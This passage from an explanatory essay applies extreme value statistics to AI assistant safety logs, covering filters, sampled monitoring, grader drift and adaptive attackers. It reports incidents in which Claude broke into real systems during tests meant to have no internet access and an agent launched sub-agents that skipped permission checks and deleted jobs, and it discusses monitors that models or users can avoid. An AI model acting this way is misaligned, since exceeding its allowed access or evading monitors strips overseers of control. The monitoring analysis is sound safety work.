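The analyst can also test whether growth in traffic changes the risk per conversation by estimating the coefficient of $\log(n_t/n_0)$ instead of fixing it at $\sigma$. A coefficient well above $\sigma$ suggests that the added conversations are riskier than the old ones, perhaps because new customers use the assistant for different tasks. If a new version is released while traffic is growing quickly, the test can't separate the effects of the two changes, so the analyst should run it within each version.

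### Days, weeks, counts and users

The table shows how precisely different blocks estimate the new version's daily risk, according to the large-sample theory of maximum likelihood. A factor of 3 means the 95% interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times it.

| Block | Maxima under the new version | Interval if the shape is known | Interval if the shape is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
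| 10,000 conversations | 900 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 3.3 |
| One day | 90 | factor of 2.5 | factor of 6.3 |
| One week | 12 | factor of 5.5 | factor of 9 |

Short blocks work best in this invented example because the tail of the scores is exactly exponential, so short blocks add almost no bias. Real scores might need longer blocks. The weekly blocks give only 12 maxima, so it is doubtful that the large-sample theory applies to them.

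Weekly blocks are useful because each covers both working days and weekends. The whole log has about 26 weekly maxima, but the week from day 85 to day 91 contains both versions. The analyst should restart the weeks on day 91, which leaves 12 complete weeks for each version.

Blocks with a fixed number of conversations need no volume correction. But if use doubles, a block of 100,000 conversations lasts half a day instead of a whole one. Some blocks then contain mostly office work and others mostly evening use, so their maxima no longer follow the same distribution. Blocks of a million conversations would lessen this problem, but 90 days at the original volume would yield only about nine of them.

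An analyst who wants to know how many users will suffer harm can use one user as the block. Suppose 20,000 people each have five conversations a day. Over 90 days each person has 450 conversations, and the chance that at least one of those 450 is harmful is 1 in 38,000. If one person has fifty alarming conversations, they contribute only one maximum, which removes the dependence between them from the data. Heavy users have more chances to reach a high score, so the volume correction applies here too. The blocks also have to end at the version change, because most users will have used both versions.

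User blocks can reveal a small group of riskier users who are hard to detect with daily blocks. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from such users, and their scores have a scale of 1.0 instead of 0.6. Their conversations would make up only about a tenth of those scoring above 7, where the typical daily maximum lies, but 44% of the harmful ones. A curve fitted to daily maxima would therefore mostly describe the other users. The analyst could look for the riskier group by comparing maxima across customers or types of task.

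Some harm takes more than one conversation. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives cyberattacks and bioweapon work as examples in which each request may look harmless on its own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. To detect such harm, the grader should score a user's whole sequence of requests, and the operator has to keep the records long enough to allow this. The commentary describes Anthropic as moving towards 30 days of retention for its most capable models. An operator with such a limit could still save each block's maximum, conversation count and version number before deleting the text.

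### Checking the fit without any harm to count

The curve uses only 90 of the nine million scores in the second half of the log, because a model fitted to all of them would mostly describe ordinary conversations. Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby (2023) criticise a related approach in hydrology, which uses moderate values as well as extremes to try to reduce the uncertainty of short records.

Comparing block sizes can expose a split that the analyst missed. Suppose the analyst fits one GEV to all 180 daily maxima and uses the formula to derive the distribution of weekly maxima. The derived distribution has a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the true weekly maxima have a mean of 7.7 and a standard deviation of 1.0. They differ because the formula treats each week as seven random draws from both versions, but nearly every real week comes from one version. With 26 weeks, however,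 the difference in means is less than two standard errors, so the analyst might well miss it.

Predicting later days is a more effective way to detect the change. Under the old version, the daily maximum exceeds 6.88 on one day in ten, so an analyst who fitted the first 90 days well would expect about three such days in the next 30. After the version change, there would be about 19.

A week of daily maxima under the new version would be enough to show that something had changed, but not to determine how dangerous the change was. Even with the shape parameter known, seven maxima give an interval of at least a factor of 27 in each direction.

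After the analyst refits the model to the new version, it predicts that the day's highest score will exceed 8.26 on one day in ten. The analyst can use later days to test this prediction too, but not the part of the curve between the highest observed score and 10.

### Events that never reach the log

AI operators often use filters that stop a conversation partway through, which can remove the events the analyst needs. Road cameras, by contrast, record a near miss whether or not somebody prevents the crash.

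Suppose a filter stops every conversation that reaches a score of 8 and deletes it from the log. Under the new version, this removes the true maximum on about one day in seven. All remaining scores are below 8, so the fitted tail will probably end near there and the estimated risk of harm will be close to zero. That estimate is correct as long as the filter works perfectly. If the filter misses one conversation in 20, the daily risk is about 0.0003, but the 90 days would contain fewer than one missed conversation above 8 on average, which is too few to fit a model to.

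The remedy is to record that the filter acted and at what score. The analyst then knows that the day's maximum was at least 8, and enters $1 - G(8)$ in the likelihood for that day instead of an exact value. This is right-censoring, whereas Belzile and Davison used left-censoring for dry weeks. The resulting model estimates what the risk would be without the filter. Multiplying that risk by the share of harmful conversations that the filter misses gives the risk with the filter, but that share has to be estimated separately, since a filter may miss subtle harm more often than crude harm.

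A gap in the records can look like a safe period. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 133 million exchanges by contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the filters for biological weapons, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reports. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of their warnings. A count of warnings for those eleven months would have been zero whatever people typed. Anthropic later ran a different classifier on the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, it flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. An analyst should therefore log whether each filter was running, so that missing values aren't counted as zeros.

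Other use is never logged, so block maxima omit any severe events that occur in it. The same commentary describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion only from the damage. It believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

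### What a small sample does to the tail

Grading every conversation is expensive, so operators sample. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors checked every completion from some common internal agent set-ups, 0.2% (1 in 500) of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all came from the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

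In the invented log, sampling 0.2% of conversations leaves 200 conversations a day. The location of the daily maxima drops from 6.91 to 3.18, so the analyst has to extrapolate more than twice as far to reach 10, and then multiply the result by 500. With the shape estimated from 90 daily maxima, the 95% interval widens from a factor of 6.3 to a factor of about 7,000. Even if the analyst knew the shape was 0, the interval would be a factor of nearly 7.

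A better plan is to give every conversation a first score that takes little compute and send only the highest-scoring ones to a grader that takes more. This works if the first score rarely ranks a severe conversation low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how the result can depend on the search. Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. It found three incidents in a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts. That scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

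The number of known incidents rose by a third because the search improved, while the models' past behaviour stayed the same. A plot of incidents by date of discovery would show a cluster in July and August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice other failures through routine monitoring, because it did not notice these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review.

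The evaluation group METR also had doubts after reviewing the August report's section on misalignment. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. In an earlier, more direct test, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

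A block maxima analysis suffers more when a model or user can avoid the monitor than when conversations are missing at random. A random 0.2% sample is small but unbiased. The conversations missing through avoidance are likely to be the severe ones, and no correction based on the sampling rate will recover them.

### Graders that drift and scores that tie

The grader is often another language model, and operators may replace it as often as they replace the assistant. Suppose a new grader scores every conversation 10% higher than the old one. The new version's apparent scale then rises from 0.6 to 0.66, and its estimated daily risk rises from 0.0058 to 0.026, although the assistant has not changed. If the new grader instead added 0.3 to every score, the estimated risk would rise by only 65%.

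An operator can detect this by keeping a fixed set of conversations, including severe ones, and scoring it with both graders. To join the two parts of the log, the analyst should regrade the old conversations with the new grader. The top hundred or so from each day are enough, but the old maximum alone is not, because the new grader may rank another conversation first. The analyst also has to reset the score that counts as harm.

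Changing a grader's input has a similar effect. One of Anthropic's monitors used Claude Opus 4.6 and read only the model's output, while another used Opus 4.8 and also read the prompt. Their scores would not be interchangeable, so moving traffic between them could look like a change in behaviour.

Ties are easier to handle. If the grader gave only whole numbers, 55% of the daily maxima under the new version would be exactly 7. The analyst can treat each 7 as a value between 6.5 and 7.5 and enter $G(7.5) - G(6.5)$ in the likelihood. This loses some precision but does not bias the fit, as long as the top grade is well above most maxima.

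### Users who adapt

Some users of an AI system look for ways to make it do harm, whereas few drivers try to cause a crash. These users can share what works, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* warns that such shifts in use can make catastrophic failures significantly more common.

Reports from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) show how quickly this can happen. On 3 November 2026, officials warned that cyber incidents would rise, although experts had not yet seen more exploitation of the flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described an increase that had begun in September. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to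 commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A log that ended in August would have contained little of this activity, and an operator who waited for the public report would have learned of it more than two months late.

The NCSC describes a relevant kind of change. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, although the weaknesses were old and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Its evidence concerns attacks on organisations rather than the logs of an AI assistant, and it did not publish a count.

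In the invented log, a change like that could happen without any change in the model or most users. The small group with a scale of 1.0 adds about 0.0045 to the daily risk. If the group's use doubled every month, it would add 0.036 after three months, six times the risk from everyone else. The group would still account for less than 1% of conversations, so total volume would barely change. Correcting for total volume would therefore miss the growth, but correcting for each group's volume would account for it if the operator could identify the group.

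Operators change their defences in response, so a fall in the daily maxima may mean that a new filter works or that attackers have moved to something the grader doesn't recognise. Having testers attack the system regularly can help to distinguish these explanations, but their attacks should be excluded from the maxima used for the estimate, because the number of attacks depends on the testing budget.

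### A range with an expiry condition

For the new version, a careful analyst might report a 0.6% daily risk of a harmful conversation at 100,000 conversations a day. The 95% range is 0.1% to 3.6%, or from about one harmful conversation every three years to one a month. This range covers only sampling error, and clustering or shared faults like those in the robotaxi recalls would widen it.

The analyst should also state the conditions under which the estimate stops applying, the most obvious being a new model version. An estimate of the old version's risk reported on day 90 would have been wrong by a factor of 28 the next day. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days apart, so a 180-day log that follows a developer's newest model will often contain at least one change. Even a prompt report can be out of date when it is published. Anthropic's *Risk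 Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August but covered events only up to 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. Mowshowitz remarks that a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long.

The estimate should also expire when the operator replaces the grader, changes a filter or gives the assistant access to new software. If use grows, the volume correction can keep the estimate valid as long as the mix of tasks stays similar. An outside warning can be a reason to redo the estimate even when the operator's own log looks normal. In December 2026 the NCSC followed its November warning with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which would have given an operator relying on summer logs good reason to redo the estimate.

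The operator can also use the log to decide when to withdraw the estimate. The daily maximum should exceed 8.26 on about three days in 30. If that level were known exactly, eight or more exceedances in 30 days would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the operator could withdraw the estimate if there were at least eight. An operator who checked every day would need sequential testing, as in Åsljung's monitor for cars.

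Frequent releases make estimation harder. A version that runs for 30 days supplies 30 daily maxima, and if the analyst estimates the shape parameter, the interval extends a factor of 24 above and below the estimate. The operator would replace the model before the analyst could narrow the interval.
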